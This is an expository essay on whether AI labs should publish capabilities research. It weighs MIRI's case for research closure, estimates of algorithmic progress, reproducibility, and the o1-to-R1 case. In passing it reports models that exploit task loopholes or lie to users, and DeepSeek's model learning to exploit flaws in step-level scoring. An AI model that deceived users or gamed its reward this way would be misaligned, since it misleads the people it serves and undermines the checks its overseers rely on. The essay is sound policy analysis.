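# Publishing AI capabilities research or keeping it private, and the risk that others build unaligned AGI

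## The claim and the terms it uses

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) who find a way to make their systems more capable can publish the finding or keep it private. Some researchers who fear that people will lose control of advanced AI think publishing is more dangerous, because it also helps every other developer, including careless ones. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose trained parameters anyone can download, lists benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny, easier safety research, wider adoption and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories.

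Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs a third of the usual computation. Its engineers can train the same model for roughly a third of the price, or spend the same money on a better one. If the laboratory publishes the method, every other developer can try it as soon as its staff have read the paper. Otherwise, the others keep paying full price until they learn the method some other way or work it out themselves.

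A saving of that size is about a year's worth of progress in methods for the whole field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Some single findings saved more. The paper cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, cut the number of operations 7.2-fold, which is a little under two years of progress at that pace. The transformer's inventors at Google published the design in 2017.

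The first developer to have such a result is the leader, and a developer that doesn't have it yet is a follower. Research is published when any developer can read and use it. It is private when whoever found it tries to keep it from outside developers, even if that fails. A private result can leak, for instance when an employee leaves for a competitor, and a follower can rediscover it independently.

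### AGI, alignment and the inputs to progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though other definitions are in use. Scher and colleagues require human-level performance in all cognitive domains, and use "artificial superintelligence" for AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *AGI is Here*, a 2026 forum post, uses a looser standard based on what its writer would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. He thinks Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 clearly meet the first three criteria and that only the last is debatable. By his standard, AGI has mostly arrived, so publishing research could do little to hasten or delay it. The dispute over publishing concerns the higher standard of doing the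 work as well as a skilled person. Some researchers would rather drop the term. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls it "highly contested" and argues that it leads the field to choose its goals badly.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Unaligned AGI is AGI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and cannot reliably correct. Today's systems show the problem in a mild form. Scher and colleagues point to models that exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to stop them. People who argue against publishing are concerned about much worse outcomes. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, says he sets a very low bar for alignment, asking only for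 a significant chance that somebody survives.

Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less computation. A cheaper training method counts even if the laboratory uses it only to save money. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some results serve both purposes, but the distinction is clear enough to state a preference about which should come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called that preference differential technological development. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, describes its usual form as speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that raise it.

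Progress in AI has four main inputs: computation, algorithms, data and skilled people. Scher and colleagues name specialised chips and better algorithms as the drivers of the current approach, and they guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The inputs can partly substitute for one another. If governments limited only computation, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. The agreement discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would address this by limiting research as well. Effective compute is a common measure that combines two of the inputs, multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method makes algorithms three times as efficient, a developer that adopts it triples its effective compute without adding chips.

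Publication gives other developers algorithms and sometimes data, but not chips or staff. It is still powerful because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one developer's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses this property to explain why a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. It also means that a follower who reads published research can skip the search and put its own researchers on something else.

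### What Soares and Bensinger claim

The clearest short statement of the case against publishing is an essay that Rob Bensinger of MIRI published in December 2022, based on notes by Nate Soares, who led the institute at the time. The essay contains no data, and Bensinger calls its thoughts "relatively informal and disorganized".

Soares starts from the view that capabilities work is a bad idea for now, whoever does it. He doubts that it leads to a solution to the alignment problem, and he thinks researchers already have plenty of AI systems to study that they don't understand. He grants that more capable systems would teach people something about alignment, but he worries about which kind of alignment research they would help. Some research goes faster when more people join, because they can divide it up. Other research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the insight before it, so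 hiring doesn't help much. Soares thinks serial work is the bottleneck. If he is right, alignment research is limited mainly by the time left before AGI, and anything that brings AGI nearer shortens that time.

Bensinger calls publishing capabilities results "even more obviously bad". He extends this to existence proofs, meaning announcements that tell others something can be done but not how. A reader commented that knowing something is possible is often the first step towards finding the method, and Bensinger agreed that it can speed others up a lot.

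Bensinger accepts that private work still brings AGI nearer on average, because information leaks out over time, but he says it can "potentially shorten" the wait by "a lot less" than published work. He puts no number on "a lot less", and how much a laboratory achieves by keeping its work private depends on that number.

In the essay, Soares also called on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI groups at Google and Facebook to pause capabilities work, or at least to stop publishing it. He noted that Anthropic already published less than OpenAI or DeepMind. He thought any one of these labs would do good by going first, whether or not the others followed, because even a small delay would help. He was not asking for a permanent halt, since MIRI's leaders believed that never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value.

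MIRI's later proposals go well beyond voluntarily keeping research private. Scher and colleagues, who work there, write that if only cautious developers stop, the rest will continue. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This is compatible with what Soares said in 2022, because six months is still a delay, but it shows how little they now expect from restraint on one side. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. They suppose that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people, but they offer no evidence for the figure, which is best read as "almost everyone".

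### The origin of "research closure"

The idea predates the essay and appears in a document Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI released a lightly edited version on 30 May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. One of the six dimensions is research closure, the practice of keeping a project's findings private through rules and culture. Yudkowsky defines it as an organisation's ability to confine its intellectual property to a trustworthy group and to prevent its release "by sheer default". The other five are trustworthy command, security against spies, commitment to the common good, a proper sense of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to compete.

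He grades projects by their level of closure. At the lowest level, which he calls token, staff may keep a discovery to themselves at some personal cost, while colleagues object that someone else will probably publish a similar idea six months later. At the improving level, an approved inner group understands why it must keep code, architecture and lessons from outsiders. At the adequate level, everybody agrees with closure, and staff share information only with colleagues who need it.

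The grading rests on how Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive. He expects a period of at least a year in which a careful project has a working AGI but cannot yet align it well enough to use it to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. During that period, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and cause a catastrophe immediately. He also guesses that others who had the project's key ideas and lessons could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time. The careful project therefore needs a lead over its competitors, which it can keep only if its findings stay private. Yudkowsky raises the same concern about followers in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he says that a handful of well-coordinated projects could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later".

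MIRI used the term "research closure" in public before the document came out. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) lists it, without a definition, among the things an adequate project would need. A year later MIRI applied a similar rule to itself, and *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes MIRI's research as "nondisclosed-by-default".

The reason given for keeping research private changed between 2017 and 2022. Yudkowsky wanted privacy so that one careful project could keep its lead and spend the time on safety. Soares and Bensinger recommend it to laboratories they consider far from adequate, because they expect it to delay AGI for everyone. Unlike Yudkowsky's reason, theirs does not require that a trustworthy project exist.

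### The argument in four premises

Neither text sets out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Any developer with the means can use a published result.
2. Some followers thereby reach AGI sooner, or come within reach of it at all.
3. This makes it more likely that someone builds unaligned AGI.
4. A private result does the same, but later or for fewer developers.

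The conclusion is that publishing a capabilities result raises the risk of unaligned AGI by more than keeping it private does.

As an invented example, AGI takes 9 units of computation with known methods, and three followers have 10, 4 and 2 units. Only the first can build it. The leader then publishes a method that needs a third of the computation, which lowers the requirement to 3 units. The first follower can now build AGI faster, the second becomes able to build it, and the third still can't. If the leader had kept the method private and it had leaked to the second follower two years later, that follower would have become able to build AGI two years later, and the first would still need 9 units. The example assumes that the followers lack only computation. A follower without the staff to make the method work gains nothing from the paper.

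Three of the premises are ordinary empirical claims. Whether followers can use a published result depends on what else they need besides the paper, and past results provide evidence about that. Whether publication brings them to AGI sooner depends on when they would have had the result anyway, which is the point of the objection Yudkowsky reports from token projects. If another laboratory will publish the same idea in six months, publishing today speeds followers up by six months at most. How soon and how widely private results spread depends on leaks and rediscovery, and there are past cases of both to study.

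Whether faster or more numerous followers make unaligned AGI more likely is harder to test, because nobody has watched several developers approach AGI under different rules of secrecy. It depends partly on how hard alignment is, what developers do under competition, which Bostrom has analysed as a race, and whether open work helps alignment researchers more than it helps careless developers. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can accept everything about how results spread and still see little harm in publishing. Informed people also disagree about the danger itself. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The majority put the chance lower, and the survey measures only opinion.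 Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats their wider case as unproven.

It helps to write the claim as a comparison of risks. Let *R*(none) be the chance that someone builds unaligned AGI if the laboratory never does the work, *R*(private) the chance if it does the work and keeps it, and *R*(published) the chance if it publishes. Soares and Bensinger hold that

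*R*(none) < *R*(private) < *R*(published).

A laboratory that has already found its cheaper method can only choose between the last two options. The right-hand inequality can hold even if the left-hand one fails, and one reader of the essay took roughly that position. He thought that some private capabilities work might do no net harm, because an alignment researcher who knows more about how to build intelligent systems can focus on a narrower range of designs. But he agreed that publishing the results would usually be "very silly".

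Private work could be dangerous even if the right-hand inequality holds. If the chance of disaster were 20 percent with publication and 19 percent without it, the argument would be sound, but keeping the work private would lower the risk by only one percentage point. The conclusion also holds only if secrecy doesn't make the leader more dangerous, because the leader has the cheaper method in both cases and the four premises concern only what followers do with it. A laboratory whose work outsiders cannot examine may miss mistakes that they would have caught. If that happens often enough, or with a serious enough mistake, *R*(private) could be the larger of the two risks.

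## How a published result becomes usable by every developer

The case against publishing starts from the premise that any developer with the means can use a published result. This is plausible because ideas, unlike chips, are nonrival, meaning that competitors can all use the same training method at once. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes software and knowledge about algorithms as nonrival. But he expected that opening up existing research would have little immediate effect, because so much of it was already public.

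A developer can still keep a nonrival idea secret, but publishing it gives up most control over who uses it. Bostrom points out that a company can both publish and patent its work, but a patent is hard to enforce against a competitor that trains its models in private or in another country.

Publication is also irreversible, because nobody can take a training method back from the people who have read about it. By contrast, a government that regrets selling chips abroad can stop the next shipment, and the chips it has already sold will be outdated in a few years. A laboratory that keeps a result private can change its mind next year, provided the result hasn't leaked. A laboratory that is unsure whether publishing would do harm therefore has a reason to wait.

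A developer can also combine methods from many papers in one model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists what changed between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and OLMo-2, whose makers published its full recipe. The newer recipe includes inventions from more than one developer: better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), a different way of encoding word order, and several changes that keep large training runs from breaking down.

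### The transformer

Google's transformer is the best-known case of a company publishing an idea that its rivals then used. Before 2017 the usual neural network for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time. Google's researchers replaced it with a design in which every position in a text can draw on the others directly, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. A year after they published the design, OpenAI used it for GPT, a language model whose T stands for "transformer". Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek later built their own models on it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms don't look very different.

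Rivals also improved on the idea and published the improvements. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, then a sister company of Google, published a better rule and Chinchilla, a model they had trained using it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes why Kaplan's rule was inaccurate: his group had tested models that were too small, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period for every training run. Anyone who followed the rule gave their models too little data. Publication can therefore spread mistakes too, although Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

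The transformer saves a developer proportionally more computation as the developer's computing budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small transformers and measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a lower level of accuracy and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that the transformer saved about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, and that even an early form of it would save about 350-fold at 2023 budgets. Both estimates are well above the 7.2-fold saving that Scher and colleagues cite. If these estimates are roughly right, Google's paper became more valuable to its rivals after they read it, because they kept buying chips, and a developer that had tested the design only on a small scale would have underestimated the saving. The estimates don't show how much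 later the rivals would have found the design without the paper.

### Effective compute: a worked example

Effective compute puts the benefit of a better algorithm in the same units as a purchase of chips:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute.

In this invented example, five developers have 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units of physical compute, and a capability needs 10 units of effective compute. All five start with an algorithmic efficiency of 1, so none can reach the capability yet. The last two columns assume that each developer's physical compute grows fivefold a year.

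| Developer | Physical compute | Effective compute after one threefold gain | After two threefold gains | Months until 10 units, no gain | Months until 10 units, one gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 18 | 54 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 36 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 22 | 14 |

If A finds the threefold gain and keeps it private, A reaches 18 units and nobody else crosses the line. If A publishes it, B also crosses, with 12 units. If a second gain of the same size is published, C crosses with 18 units and D falls just short.

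If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold gain saves it ln 3 / ln 5 years, or about eight months. C, D and E all save that much time. A developer whose compute only doubles each year would save 19 months. Publication therefore saves the most time for followers who can't buy chips quickly, provided they have enough chips to use the method at all.

The eight-month saving holds only if the follower's algorithms would not otherwise improve. If they also improve threefold a year from other sources, the follower's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the published method saves only about five months. The saving would be smaller still if the follower would have found the same method independently.

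Multiplying gains together can also overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements whose individual savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but they measured a combined saving of 7.9-fold. If two threefold gains overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, they would give about 4.4-fold instead of ninefold. C would then have 8.7 units and fall short of the line.

### How fast algorithms improve

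A threefold gain equals one year of progress for the whole field at the rate Scher and colleagues use. Many older estimates are close to that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. More recent work has produced higher estimates with very wide ranges.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the number of operations *F* used to train it:

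*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families, chosen because models in a family share a training recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

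The weak point is the estimate of *k*. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies fourfold progress a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments call into question.

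MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, examines how quickly followers can reach a capability that someone else already has. Scher took various scores on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the least computation anyone had used to reach each one. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year in an average he weighted by judgement. The rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

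A commenter on the full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, because later models would look very efficient beside them. Scher excluded both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that claim. The commenter still thought the method overestimated the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up.

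Scher's catch-up rate is more relevant to publication than a rate for the leading models, because it concerns followers. But it doesn't isolate what followers learn from reading papers. Scher notes that they can train a small model on text written by a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model but no publication. They also learn from the leader's success that a capability is possible.

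Ho's best guess, after reviewing the literature for Epoch AI, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The uncertainty ranges in the studies he collected span 1.1-fold to 300-fold, partly because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used. Some studies also cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, while others include part of what comes after it, such as training a model to reason before it answers. Estimates also depend on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with a bit more computation, while a hard target makes them look responsible for nearly all the progress.

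At a rate of sixfold a year, a threefold saving equals about seven months of the field's progress. At Scher's 20-fold rate, it equals four or five months. The older rate implies a full year, which may therefore overstate how much a leader gives away in one paper, although publication still gives everyone the saving immediately.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a single rate of algorithmic progress applies to all developers. An earlier study by Ho estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, Gundlach's group could account for less than a tenfold gain. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold only by extrapolating to the much larger compute budgets of 2023, and 88 percent of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. A small developer would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain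 over a decade, less than it got from better hardware. Ho takes the result seriously but objects that it depends on "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, publication helps small followers less than the formula suggests, but helps large ones nearly as much as it suggests. In the worked example, B needs only a 2.5-fold gain to reach the threshold, so it would still do so if the method worked slightly less well at its scale. E would fall further behind. This weakens the idea that a published method puts AGI within everybody's reach, but it does little to ease the worry about a few large companies racing each other.

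Much of the measured progress may also come from data. Patel and Han trained models with every combination of seven public recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge had argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han's models were tiny by current standards, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models. But if data matters this much at the frontier, a laboratory that publishes its model design and keeps its data private gives away less than the overall rates imply.

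### Whether followers can use what they read

A follower who has the paper may still be unable to use the result. The most obvious obstacle is a lack of computing power, as with D and E in the example, but a follower may also lack the skill. Bostrom notes that companies do original research partly to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and apply what others discover. Copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator explains it freely, so the originator keeps a head start.

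Followers need some tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have but haven't written down. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older optimiser once they processed more than 128 examples at a time, but they cite later work in which other researchers got that optimiser to perform almost as well as the modern one by choosing the right settings. They also remark that the field needed years after the transformer design was public to learn how best to scale it.

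Attempts to reproduce published papers give a rough measure of this obstacle. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. A skilled person can therefore often work from the text alone, but more than a third of the attempts failed.

AI agents could make published results easier to use by supplying some of the skill a developer lacks. They are already very good at rerunning a paper's released code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, the best agent scored 100 percent and the next four scored 97.4 percent.

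Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild a method from its description. The PaperBench test asks them to replicate 20 papers from scratch, and graders give partial credit for each piece of the work. The best score in the original 2025 tests was 21 percent, according to Snorkel AI's *PaperBench*. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) reports that a system called AiScientist scored 33.7 percent, eleven points above the strongest system its developers compared it with under the same conditions.

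Salunkhe and colleagues studied how much the authors' materials help AI agents reproduce a paper's results. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, and had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each. For about a third of the papers, the authors had released code, data and trained model parameters, and the best agent reproduced 41 percent of those results. The best rate was 27 percent when the parameters were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent when there was no code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent that did best with full materials, reproduced 12 percent without code.

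Unsuccessful runs used only 29 percent of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computation doesn't explain the failures. The most common mistake was writing out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A human engineer would know to check, and future agents may learn to. The two stronger agents in this study already made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones.

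These rates probably understate what a well-equipped follower could do with agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. They also counted a run as a success only if it came close to the published number, while a follower that wants cheaper training may be satisfied with most of the gain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully or partly succeeded on two thirds of the papers for which it had to train the model. Each run cost about $12 and each confirmed reproduction about $66, so a follower could afford to try hundreds of papers.

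On the other hand, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's claim and excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on one high-end chip. Reproducing such an experiment is much easier than making a method work in a training run on thousands of chips. Ho cites OpenAI researcher Alex Paino, who says many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A follower without the chips to test an idea at full size can't tell whether it will hold up, and a better coding agent won't solve that. But if a leader publishes results from its own large runs, followers can skip those expensive tests.

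Some published results are also wrong or fragile, so a follower that reads everything still has to find out which ones are reliable. In summer 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from another leading conference, ICML. Its guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, warns that many AI papers come without code. Abid's summary of the event, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the 2,226 papers that participants examined. The judge counted 266 papers, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced, and found a false or contested claim in 23 percent. Teams sometimes disagreed about the same paper, so these figures reflect hurried work as well as bad papers.

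A published result is most likely to be usable when it comes with code and the developer is a large laboratory that already has chips and experienced staff. It is much less likely to be usable by a small group that has only the text of the paper. AI agents are narrowing the difference in skill, but so far mainly for results whose authors have already shared most of what others need to use them.

### Openness and the incentive to do research

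Another objection is that openness could leave developers with fewer results to share. Bostrom describes an old economic argument, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, that companies invest in research because they expect to profit from exclusive use of their inventions. If every company had to publish, each would profit less from its discoveries and might spend less on research. Knowledge would spread faster but grow more slowly, and followers could end up with less of it than under secrecy.

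Bostrom doesn't think this would remove every incentive. Companies would still want absorptive capacity, and whoever originated an idea would still have a head start while others copied it. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads. In AI that could be a large stock of chips, since a better training method makes each chip more productive. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory finds it easier to hire good people. Openness also reduces the work that companies unknowingly duplicate. Bostrom concludes that the overall effect of a general rule could be positive or negative.

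Bostrom distinguishes a rule that makes every laboratory share its discoveries from one laboratory's decision to be more open. When only one laboratory opens up, its competitors can still keep their own discoveries and profit from them, so the incentive to do research falls much less and the benefits of sharing remain. Bostrom therefore thinks it plausible that such a decision speeds up progress, especially when the research is theoretical or improves a process. He mentions an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which freely shared inventions drive out so much commercial research that growth slows, but only under some assumptions.

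Soares and Bensinger are advising individual laboratories, so the objection from incentives does little to weaken their case, but it matters more for laws. A government that banned publication but allowed private research would let companies keep more of the profit from their discoveries. By Schumpeter's reasoning, they might then spend more on capabilities research than they do now, although they would waste some of the money repeating each other's work.

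## Degrees of disclosure, from a rumour to released code

A law against publication would have to define publishing, which is difficult because research can be partly disclosed. A company can announce a test score without explaining how it got it, or describe a method in detail but keep the code private. The usual steps from private to published run roughly in this order.

| What the leader discloses | What a follower learns | What the follower still has to find |
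| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | Everything, including whether the idea is worth trying |
| A rumour | Somebody may have made progress in some area | Whether the rumour is true, and how large the gain is |
| A benchmark score or demonstration | The thing works, and how well | The method and its cost |
| A product others can query | Where the system succeeds and fails, on questions of the follower's choosing | The method |
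| A sketch of the method | Which family of methods to try | The details that make it work |
| A full paper | The steps, and often how the alternatives compared | Code, settings and data that the authors left out |
| Code and training settings | How to repeat the work | Enough chips, and the data if the leader keeps it |
| Trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model | Little more about the method, but the follower now has the model itself | Nothing, if the follower only wants to use it |

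A rumour is weak evidence, but a follower may act on it without believing it, because assigning two researchers to the question for a month takes few resources. A product is more useful to followers than a test score because they can use it to check whether the leader picked flattering tests, and can train their own models on its answers.

Published work can be hard to turn back into working code. For this reason, Krakovna (2016) argued in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, that sharing papers and data is less dangerous than sharing code.

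How much each step gives away also depends on the idea. If there is one obvious way to do a task and others hadn't tried it only because they doubted it would work, a score gives away nearly everything. If the leader needed a clever trick, a score prompts others to look for it but doesn't help them much in finding it.

### What an existence proof is worth

An existence proof helps a follower decide where to spend its money and how long to persist after failures. In an invented example, a follower thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a line of research can work and that, if it can, each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. The first attempt then has a 6 percent chance of success (0.2 × 0.3). The follower considers an attempt worth its cost if the chance is at least 5 percent, so it tries once.

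If that attempt fails, the follower's estimate of the chance that the research can work falls, by Bayes' rule, from 20 to about 15 percent. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 4.5 percent, so the follower gives up.

If a competitor announces only that the idea works, each attempt by the follower has a 30 percent chance of success, and a failure is no longer evidence against the idea, so the follower keeps trying. Its chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, compared with 6 percent before the announcement.

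The effect is much smaller if the follower was already confident. If it had been 90 percent sure at the start, it would have made all three attempts anyway, with a 59 percent chance of success, and the announcement would have raised that chance by only seven points. The example also assumes the follower can do what the leader did. If the leader's success depended on chips or data the follower lacks, 30 percent is too high.

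Rob Bensinger's 2022 essay *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* advises against both bare announcements and full papers. In a comment, a reader called Brook said they thought the essay treated two different levels of harm as one. Brook considered a bare announcement "clearly better than publishing your full results", but much more harmful than silence while other people are still doing capabilities research, and most harmful when they have some idea where the laboratory had been looking. Bensinger didn't dispute the ranking.

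Neither of them tried to say whether the harm from the announcement is closer to that of silence or that of the full paper. The invented example suggests that no general answer exists. An announcement may cause most of the harm that the full paper would if nobody believed in the idea, but very little of it if every large laboratory is already pursuing the idea.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented recent case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a model called o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This training taught o1 to write out a long chain of thought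 before answering. Two graphs showed its accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

This revealed far more than the fact that such a model could be built. Other developers got scores, a sketch of the method and, on the same day, an early version called o1-preview that they could query. OpenAI did not publish the details of the algorithm, the rewards or the training data. It published several sample chains of thought but hid the raw ones from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interprets this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers training on o1's reasoning.

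Three OpenAI researchers gave a little more detail in a talk that the company posted on 4 October. They described in general terms how o1 breaks problems into steps and corrects its errors, but left a lot unexplained. One commenter on *OpenAI o1*, a forum thread about the announcement, was "pretty confused about what they did exactly".

Alibaba's Qwen team released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. By DeepSeek's figures, it solved 50 percent of the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI had reported 44.6 percent for o1-preview. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 54.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview.

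DeepSeek's paper on its own model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is dated 22 January, 132 days after OpenAI's announcement. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2 percent for a newer version of o1. On the science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. DeepSeek released the weights as well as the paper.

The paper explains the core of the training method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a simple rule gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, for instance 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then compares each answer with its group:

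*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one answer in four is correct, it gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't need the second network, usually as large as the model itself, that older methods use to estimate how well an answer is going. Trained this way, with no worked examples to imitate, DeepSeek's existing base model improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the AIME. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and further rounds of training at the end, partly because the first model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

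DeepSeek also published its failures, which can save followers as much time as publishing its successes. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. But its researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search got stuck. Other researchers had been exploring both approaches, and anyone who read the paper could reassign researchers to something more promising.

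Another negative result cost more to obtain. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47 percent on the AIME. Training the same model on answers written by R1 gave 72.6 percent. A small developer could learn from this that training on a stronger model's answers was cheaper and worked better. Negative results can also mislead. DeepSeek warned that its failures don't rule out the approaches it abandoned, and a developer that drops them may miss a version that works.

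Outside groups started working on R1 almost immediately. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites Open R1, a public Hugging Face project that already existed in January. On 17 March, 54 days after DeepSeek's paper, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released *DAPO* (2025). They started from the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used in its smaller experiment and reached 50 percent on the AIME in half as many training steps.

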